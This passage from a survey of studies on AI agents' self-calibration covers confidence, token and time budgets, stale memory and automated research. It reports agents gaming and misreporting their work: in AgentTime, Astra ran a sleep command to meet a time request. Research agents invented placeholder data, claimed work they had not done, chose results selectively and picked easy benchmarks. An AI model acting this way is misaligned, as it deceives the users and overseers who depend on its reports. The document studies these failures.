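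Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It took fewer doubtful contracts, though it had become no better at telling which ones it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time, even when it had failed half of its earlier contracts.

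These models date from 2025 or earlier. Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before deciding whether to accept it. In a related test on 1,140 programming tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so greater skill doesn't reliably bring better self-assessment.

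### Confidence during a task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better as they work. They gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked for an estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually completed, which at first improved discrimination. But it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

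Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell at least as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so a rule that stopped the agent when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs too. A reviewer built on the same model saw the finished patches and gave them an average 61% chance of success.

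The way the researchers asked may explain part of the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the task and told it they were judging the accuracy of its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues had another copy of the model read the record of the work and look for signs of confusion, and they used harder tasks and different models. In both experiments, a change in confidence did not reliably predict whether the agent would succeed.

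### Self-assessment in a simulated home

Coding agents often can't see whether their work has succeeded, because the tests that decide this are hidden. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which the result is usually visible. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled a character in a simulated home and attempted 100 tasks, such as finding some bread and eating it, or mopping up a stain and then sitting down. In about half of the runs, the simulator caused at least one mishap, such as making the character drop what it was holding.

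On each turn, the model reported which requirements it had met and whether its last action had helped, and predicted which requirements it would have met by the end. It gave its confidence in each judgment. An answer about the requirements counted as correct only if it matched the simulator's record exactly.

Before starting, the models expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered these forecasts as they worked, and all eight judged their success more accurately after finishing than before starting. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.55 for the first forecasts and from 0.09 to 0.35 for the final judgments. Later information probably helped here because the agent could see the results of its actions, such as bread on the floor, whereas a code reviewer who can't run the tests can judge a patch only by how it looks. This explanation is untested, since the two experiments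 also used different models and measures.

The models got worse at judging their progress as a run went on. By the last third, they overestimated it by 11 to 22 percentage points. At the start, an agent can correctly report that it has done nothing. Later it has to check both what it has just done and whether its earlier work still holds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash picked up a mop and correctly reported progress, then dropped it and wrongly reported no change, with 99% confidence both times.

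When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the share of requirements it expected to meet rose by 31 points on average, and the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27 points.

Yang and colleagues reduced the ECE of the first forecasts to between 0.07 and 0.13 by fitting a simple recalibration formula on some tasks and applying it to others. But a low ECE can be misleading. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments of whether an action had helped, the formula produced an almost perfect ECE of 0.0003 by assigning nearly the same confidence to every judgment. The model's AUROC on these judgments was only 0.53 before recalibration, so its confidence gave almost no help in finding the errors.

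### Estimating the remaining cost

Budget awareness is the ability to judge, during a task, how much time, money or computing the task still needs and whether the agent can finish it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it by replaying recorded runs. An agent first did a task without a budget limit, and the researchers logged how many tokens each turn used. They then showed the same model the recording up to the end of the first turn, along with the tokens used so far and a total budget. The model had to give a range for the tokens it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it judged that the task could no longer succeed within the budget.

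The researchers repeated the question for every turn except the last and compared each answer with what the run went on to use. Asking about a recorded run keeps the resources used to answer the questions separate from those used for the task.

A range from L to H scores zero if the true remaining cost R lies outside it. Otherwise it scores 1 − (H − L)/R, with a minimum of zero. If the task needs 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 600 to 900 scores zero because it excludes 1,000, and a range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero because its width equals R.

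Lin and colleagues tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required several searches, software repairs, and a simulated supply business with limits on spending, time and storage. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it, though one of the paper's headings reads "almost all". On successful runs, the models' estimated ranges contained the true figure at most 50% of the time, and less than 25% of the time in 12 of the 20 combinations.

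Skill at the task did little to improve the estimates. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 76%, but its ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but its ranges contained the true cost 37% of the time.

In the supply business, a simple formula often predicted spending as well as the agents did. If an agent has spent C after k of T turns, the formula assumes that spending will continue at the same rate and predicts a remaining cost of (C/k) × T − C. For example, if the agent has spent $90,000 in three of eleven turns, the formula predicts another $240,000. The agents had an advantage in predicting how much storage they would use, especially early in a run.

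*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), by Bai, Huang and colleagues, reports the same optimism before a task begins. Agents could inspect a software problem before predicting how many tokens they would use on it. Their predictions were systematically too low, and the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Part of the error is unavoidable, since the same agent's token use varies between runs of the same task.

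Token use is also hard to predict because a coding agent usually rereads its whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a run of n turns reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. A 10-turn run reads 55,000 tokens and a 20-turn run reads 210,000, so an agent that expects 10 turns but needs 20 will underestimate its reading by a factor of almost four. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that agents predicted how many tokens they would write more accurately than how many they would read. Lin and colleagues left rereading out of their token counts, so rereading can't explain the underestimates in their experiment.

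### Stopping doomed runs early

Agents were also slow to detect failure. On runs that eventually failed, the models in Lin and colleagues' experiment still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem in token use. Models generally used more tokens per problem on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

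Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible". In the table, "false alarms" means the share of estimates on successful runs in which the model wrongly answered "impossible".

| Model | False alarms | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 124 of 215 | 64% |
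| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 123 of 221 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 101 of 183 | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.9% | 140 of 306 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 62 of 169 | 28% |

The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished job. Suppose that 100 runs cost $5 each and 40 of them fail. If the rule saves half the cost of the failed runs and loses three successes, it saves $100, so it is worthwhile only if a finished job is worth less than about $33. The saving is smaller in practice because asking the model after every turn also uses tokens. On the search questions, most runs were so short that the rule saved almost nothing.

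Training can improve these judgments, but mainly the simpler ones. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from the box puzzle. Its accuracy at judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so the original score was worse than guessing, and much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format. After further training by trial and error, its ranges contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when moved to a different kind of task.

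Lin and colleagues ran the five main models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and newer models that reason for longer might estimate costs better. Their experiment also doesn't show how an agent would behave if it received its own warnings while working.

### Keeping to a requested time

A user may also tell an agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested such requests in *AgentTime*, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks ranged from exam questions to software projects and automated research. They asked each agent to work for a "full" period and to do its best in that time. Each task had three versions, each typically requesting four times as long as the one before, and the requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's environment measured each run.

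The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factors by which runs miss the requested time. If the request is 60 minutes, runs of 30 and 120 minutes both miss by a factor of 2. In separate sessions, the agents estimated how long each task would take and then did it with no time request.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
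| Typical deviation from the request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Median runtime with no request | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical forecast error | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work 16 times longer, it worked only 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Fable adjusted its working time more on open-ended projects, where there is always something left to improve. The agents used different scaffolds, but when the researchers swapped Fable's and Astra's on 34 tasks, most of the gap remained.

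An agent has no internal clock, so it has to check the time. Fable sometimes did so too late. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after fifteen. The agents also relied on timestamps and other clues to estimate how long finished work had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see its session, but by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed those clues. Without them, Fable's and Astra's estimates were off by a factor of about 2.6.

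An agent that finishes on time may not have worked the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the records of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish its work and then ran a sleep command until the time was nearly up. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may have been useful. The agent had been told to work for the full period, so sleeping met the time request without doing what the user wanted. Sleeping isn't evidence that the agent was trying to deceive anyone, though.

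Extra time often made no difference to the result. Each agent scored the same on nearly two thirds of the tasks whether it was asked to work for the longest time or the shortest, and scored higher with the longest time on only about a quarter. But stopping early sometimes led to a much lower score. On one computer task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

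### Why token and time estimates disagree

Agents underestimated the tokens they needed in both studies of token use, but their runtime forecasts in AgentTime were mostly too high. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, so only the agents' token estimates err in the same direction as people's.

These results can both be right because tokens and minutes are different quantities. Runtime is roughly

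(tokens generated ÷ tokens per second) + time spent waiting for tools.

Suppose an agent expects to write 20,000 tokens at 20 tokens per second, so it forecasts about 17 minutes. If it writes 40,000 tokens at 80 per second instead, it finishes in about 8 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for tools. Its forecast was half the actual number of tokens but twice the actual time. Fable generated about 80 tokens per second in some of the AgentTime tests, but the experiment didn't show what speed the agents assumed.

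They may instead start from how long people take, which their training text describes far more often than the speed of AI agents. In an early study for AgentTime, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. The models were therefore not simply repeating human times, but they may have adjusted them too little. Other early tests suggest a habitual guess, because two models predicted fairly similar times despite working at very different speeds. When asked to rebuild various programs, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. In the main study, however, the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual runtimes, so a single habitual guess doesn't explain them.

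The form of the question probably matters too. In BAGEN, giving a range implies that the model can finish within the budget, so if the run goes over, the range was almost always too low. But Lin and colleagues also found underestimates in a pilot study in which models gave a single number before starting, and Bai and colleagues also found underestimates before the start. Neither the use of ranges nor the timing of the question can therefore fully explain the underestimates.

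The difference between models doesn't seem large enough to explain the differing results either. Lin and colleagues used older models with little reasoning, while the main AgentTime tests used newer ones at maximum effort. But Opus 4.7 underestimated its tokens in BAGEN, and its successor Opus 4.8 slightly overestimated its time in the early AgentTime tests.

Some time forecasts may have been reasonable estimates for jobs that the agent didn't finish. In AgentTime, agents without a time request stopped whenever they chose. If one stopped after six minutes with the work incomplete, a forecast of fifteen minutes would count as too high, even if finishing the work properly would have taken fifteen. In BAGEN, by contrast, many failed runs continued until they used up the budget, which made forecasts more likely to be too low. Analysing the forecasts for successful and failed runs separately would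 test this explanation.

None of these studies asked the same agent to forecast both tokens and minutes for the same run, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from wrong assumptions about speed and how much from differences in the tasks, the questions and the point at which agents stop.

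## Experiments on outdated beliefs about the world

A stale belief was true when the agent formed it but has since become false. Better reasoning does little to fix it, because the agent may already be reasoning correctly from the outdated belief.

Suppose an agent pays the bills of a small manufacturer, and one supplier, Harlow Metals, changes banks. The agent could send money to the old account for any of three reasons. The model's training text may have included an old Harlow invoice. Or, when the agent paid Harlow in March, it may have saved the account number in its long-term memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. Or it may have looked up the right number at nine and started preparing 300 payments, then sent them at eleven, after Harlow had changed its details at ten. Searching the web or checking the company's records could correct the first error. Keeping the notes up to date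 could prevent the second, and checking the account number again just before paying could prevent the third.

### Facts fixed at the training cutoff

The time between a model's training cutoff and its release varies widely. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists both dates for 20 models. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, 13 months after its January 2025 cutoff, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, two months after its May 2026 cutoff. Training text also keeps aging while a model is in use. By September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's newest training text was 20 months old.

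An old training cutoff does little harm if the model accepts that time has passed and looks things up, but some models don't readily accept it. Storyboard18 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025, and that it repeatedly insisted the year was still 2024. Even search results don't always convince a model. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) records Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning on questions about the news. The model correctly named the head of the US Department of War, but only after suspecting that the news stories from 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality. On another question, it decided that the search results were simulated and that someone was testing it. Its answers were nearly always reasonable, so the confusion mostly wasted tokens. Such confusion is more dangerous in an agent that acts,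 as in the incidents where agents mistook the real internet for a simulation.

Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain this confusion. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind trained several copies of one base model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the same 10,000 prompts and varied only the example responses. The confusion appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when other developers' models had. Deleting the prompts that mentioned dates had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with another model's removed the confusion. Developers may therefore need to add good examples as well as filter out bad ones.

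A model can also assume a wrong date without stating it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) points out that naming PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics implies a year between 2018 and 2021.

None of these tests covers the models of late 2026. Later training cutoffs should help, but facts such as a supplier's bank details can change the day after any cutoff.

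### Why memory search returns expired notes

A long-running agent collects more notes than fit in its context window, so software has to choose a few for each question. The software usually converts the question and every note into embeddings, which are lists of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. The question "What is Harlow's account number?" doesn't contain an account number, so a note with the old number and a note with the new one match it about equally well, and the comparison doesn't favour the newer note.

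*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect on real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On 468 test questions, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the outdated version usually remained among the five notes the search returned, and one of the two models answering from these notes did worse than with the unsorted search.

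Overwriting the old note avoids this, but the software must first detect that both notes describe the same fact. A method that looked for exact full names put the current fact first on 97% of questions when every note used the full name. The figure fell to 17% when later notes used short forms, such as a surname alone. This method could treat "Harlow Metals" and "Harlow" as two suppliers with two accounts. Adding a list of alternative names raised the figure to 78%.

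### STALE: whether agents notice an expired memory

People rarely say when something they mentioned months ago is no longer true. A user who cycles to work might mention a broken leg but not the bicycle, and an assistant planning their commute has to infer that they can't cycle. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, with the two relevant conversations placed among unrelated ones in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, a change in one fact means that a different one no longer holds.

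Each scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in all. A recognition question asks directly whether the old belief still holds. A premise question assumes the old belief is true, and the model passes if it objects. An adaptation question mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, and the model passes if its answer fits the new situation. For Harlow, the three questions might be "Does Harlow still bank with First National?", "Please pay Harlow at First National" and "Please pay Harlow's invoice."

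The table gives the percentage of questions passed. In each pair, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second for changes to a linked fact. The last six systems add memory software to GPT-4o mini.

| System | Recognition | Premise | Adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
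| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 2.6 |
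| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |

Models often went along with a premise that they could identify as outdated when asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes when asked about them, but objected to only 30% of the questions that presupposed the old versions of the same facts. An overseer who quizzes an agent on what it knows would therefore overestimate how safely it acts.

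LightMem's search returned the new information for 77.5% of the premise questions, but the system still failed 99% of those. The problem began when the new information arrived. LightMem then retrieved the matching old note in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory.

A few of the failures may be defensible. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later reports finding a desert scorpion in a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone visiting Arizona could report the same thing, so a careful assistant would ask whether the user had moved.

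### Repairing the memory

CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built, sorts out conflicts when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. A model reviews the related notes and marks each as active, outdated, replaced or unresolved. It also searches linked topics, since a house move may affect a commute. The answering model can then rely only on notes that passed this review. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better recognition and more objections to false premises. Its adaptation score was still well below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no memory software.

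Some repairs work by recording which notes depend on others. If Harlow's account number changes, a payment schedule that uses it also needs review. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store these links as a graph. When new evidence replaces a note, their system follows the links and marks the dependent notes as needing verification or as useful only for history. It keeps the old text, which an accountant may need to trace a past payment. A simpler system that rewrote notes in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past.

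PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. But tracking dependencies probably explains little of that lead. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old notes, so the answering model usually received the relevant ones even without dependency tracking. Removing the separate check for outdated premises reduced accuracy much more, to 83%. Wang and colleagues supplied the dependency links by hand, whereas a working agent would have to infer them.

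### When nothing announces the change

CUPMem and PACMI start a review only when they receive new information. If Harlow's details change in a database and nobody tells the agent, neither system starts one. Ren and Zhang (2026) tested this case in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, using 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B attempted each task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers changed the records that determined the right answer and did not tell the agent. They left the records unchanged in a parallel set of runs so they could separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task.

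They treat each remembered result as a choice between trusting it, checking it and solving the task again. The agent saves each result with the facts behind it. For a payment, these might be the phone number and the email address that belonged to it. Before the agent reuses the result, ordinary software looks those facts up again without calling the language model. The success rates and costs below come from the 700 tasks in the main comparison.

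| | Trust | Check | Solve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with unchanged records | 83.4% | 80.7% | 72.4% |
| Success after the change | 18.4% | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| Model cost per success, unchanged records | $0.014 | $0.012 | $0.033 |
| Model cost per success after the change | $0.063 | $0.023 | $0.035 |
| Wrong-target actions in 849 attempts after the change | 143 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong-target actions included payments to outdated recipients and texts to reassigned phone numbers. Yet on tasks that required an action, the trusting agent succeeded slightly more often after the change (43.3%) than the checking agent did (40.6%), because its notes helped it finish within the step limit. A manager who counted only completed tasks would therefore have preferred the trusting agent, despite its misdirected payments.

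Checks can also miss changes. To confirm which song a user plays most, the software looked up only the few songs that had ranked highest before. When Ren and Zhang moved a lower-ranked item to the top, this check missed the change in all 18 cases. A full scan caught every one but needed about three times as many lookups. The researchers also wrote the checks for the 700 tasks by hand. On 87 other tasks, the model wrote its own checks. Its success rate after the change was then 55.9%, about the same as when it solved the tasks again (55.2%), and checking cost 23% less.

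### When to check again

The choice between trusting and checking follows the same logic as the value of computation. Let p be the chance that a fact has expired, L the loss from acting on it if it has, and c the cost of checking. The agent should check when

p × L > c.

(Strictly, L is the extra loss compared with finding the expired fact in time and looking up the new one.)

The chance p that a fact has expired grows with its age. If facts of a certain kind expire at a steady rate r, then p = 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup> for a fact of age t. Suppose that suppliers change banks once every ten years on average, that a phone call to confirm the account costs $10, and that a misdirected payment is lost for good. The call becomes worthwhile once the note is about six months old for a $200 invoice, and after about two days for a $20,000 invoice, so the agent should call before almost every large payment.

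Solving the task again is the third option. If it costs S and reusing a valid result costs R, checking first costs c + pS + (1 − p)R on average. That is cheaper than solving again when

c < (1 − p)(S − R).

If S is $1.00 and R is $0.10, a check is worth up to $0.81 when the chance of expiry is 10%, but only $0.18 when it is 80%. In a separate simulation, Ren and Zhang found that when an answer depended on many facts, checking them all cost as much as starting again.

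Many systems use a cruder rule and discard every note after a fixed period. Ren and Zhang compared such time limits with a version of their checking method over ten sessions, with changes at irregular times. After a relevant change, the agent succeeded 70.1% of the time with the best fixed limit and 89.1% with checking. The shortest limit also made the agent redo work that was still valid. While only irrelevant records were changing, the agent made about seven model calls per session with that limit and about one with checking.

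### Judging the age of information

To apply the rule while it works, an agent has to notice how much time has passed since it last looked. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations between users and agents. Each ends with a question that the agent can answer from something it looked up earlier or by looking again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation with different delays before the last question, using shorter delays for subjects that change quickly, such as share prices, than for slower ones, such as published regulations. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference between answering from the earlier lookup and looking again.

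The score averages two rates: how often a model looked again when people thought it should, and how often it answered directly when people thought that was enough. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, even though the researchers had removed the cases that people found doubtful.

Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not they needed to. The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning records contained a timestamp.

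A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training on part of the data greatly improved small open models, so the weakness looks correctable. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. The benchmark measures agreement with people, who may misjudge how quickly a price or a booking changes.

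### What constructed scenarios leave out

Researchers build these tests around facts they know have changed. StaleWorld, the benchmark behind Ren and Zhang's results, changed the answer to every task in its main test. The 65-point drop in success therefore measures the damage from a change, not how often changes happen. Estimating losses in a real accounts department would require counting how often suppliers' details change, which also determines p in the rule above.

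The tests also mostly treat newer information as true. An email announcing new bank details may come from a fraudster, and an agent trained to accept every update would be easy to defraud. STALE rewards a model for acting on the latest evidence and has no scenarios in which that evidence is false. Ren and Zhang did plant false notes in memory, and their software rejected them all, but those notes contradicted the facts saved alongside them, an obvious mismatch that a competent fraudster would avoid.

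Most scenarios are also short and tidy, whereas a business trial can run for months and involve thousands of notes. In one such trial, an agent running a café forgot its own orders.

Researchers have studied changes during a single task the least. StaleWorld alters records only between attempts, and TicToc varies only the delay before the user's last message. Neither covers a change in the two hours between looking up Harlow's account and sending the money. Ordinary software can guard against such a change without any judgment from the agent, by combining the check and the payment in one operation that fails if the record has changed.

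## Studies of research agents that cannot test everything

An agent can recheck a supplier's bank details in seconds, but checking a scientific belief often means running an experiment, which may take days or months however fast the agent thinks.

### How experiments limit the speed of research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking (reading, planning, writing code and analysing results) and 10 waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster gets through the 90 days of thinking in about two hours. The experiments still take ten days, so the whole project runs only about ten times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction w of the work and everything else speeds up by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

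1 / [w + (1 − w)/s].

This can never exceed 1/w. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law.

People who work with AI do report speed-ups of this size. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, quote the physicist Brian Keith Spears, who compressed six months of work into six hours with a language model and called it a "factor of 1000". (Six months contain about 4,400 hours, so the ratio is nearer 730.)

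Faster thinking also makes shortcuts more tempting. In the original project, skipping half of the experiments saves 5 days out of 100. After the speed-up, it saves 5 days out of about 10, while speeding up the thinking further would save at most two hours. Anyone in a hurry then has a strong reason to replace a proper test with a smaller one or with a guess from theory.

### Tests that agents cut short

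Trehan and Chopra tried to take four machine-learning ideas to finished papers with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and judged the work, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three of the four projects failed. In one, the program hit its time limits with 1% of the training steps complete. The coding agent treated the delay as an error and switched to a simpler standard method that didn't test the original idea. The agents also went ahead with a comparison even though their version of an existing method performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless. The fourth project produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. Four attempts with 2025 models can't show how common such failures are.

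Newer agents with more resources also cut their tests short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

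The agents handled the engineering well and started from hypotheses much like the authors'. But they dropped those hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

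Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of experiments can't explain these failures. Dishonesty doesn't seem to be the cause either. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the data went against them. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but a run with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the same failures.

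Other agents have behaved worse. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses in which agents whose experiments had crashed made up placeholder data and reported results as if the analysis had worked.

### Selective reporting, easy benchmarks and leaked test data

Machine-learning researchers train a program on one set of examples, compare versions of it on a second (the validation set), and keep a third (the test set) for a single final measurement. If they use test scores to choose between versions, the winning version's score will be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

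Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make this mistake. They invented a task so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, and the system has to build a program that predicts which strings the rule accepts.

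The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on every score. They reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose a candidate 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
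|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A sound procedure would have ignored the test scores, so its choices would not have changed.

An agent that tests many ideas and reports only the best result can appear to have made a discovery even when none of the ideas work. If it tests 20 useless ideas and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 64% of the time. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed the selection that broke the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. *Dead Science Walking*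 (2026) argues that faster research could make this problem worse, because future agents will learn from a published record that leaves out the failures. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

Luo and colleagues also asked the systems to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, without revealing how difficult each one was. When the list showed the best previous score on each benchmark, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the figure was 18.0%. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, regardless of difficulty. Someone who saw only its finished papers might mistake this for cherry-picking.

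To detect leaks, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that hadn't trained on the test set could score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on it. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, because it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

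Such faults are hard to see in a finished paper. An AI auditor that read only the papers classified 51% of cases correctly, which is about chance. When also given the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Both research systems date from 2025, and later systems may select their results more carefully.

### Claims that outrun the experiment

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on open problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed the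 check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

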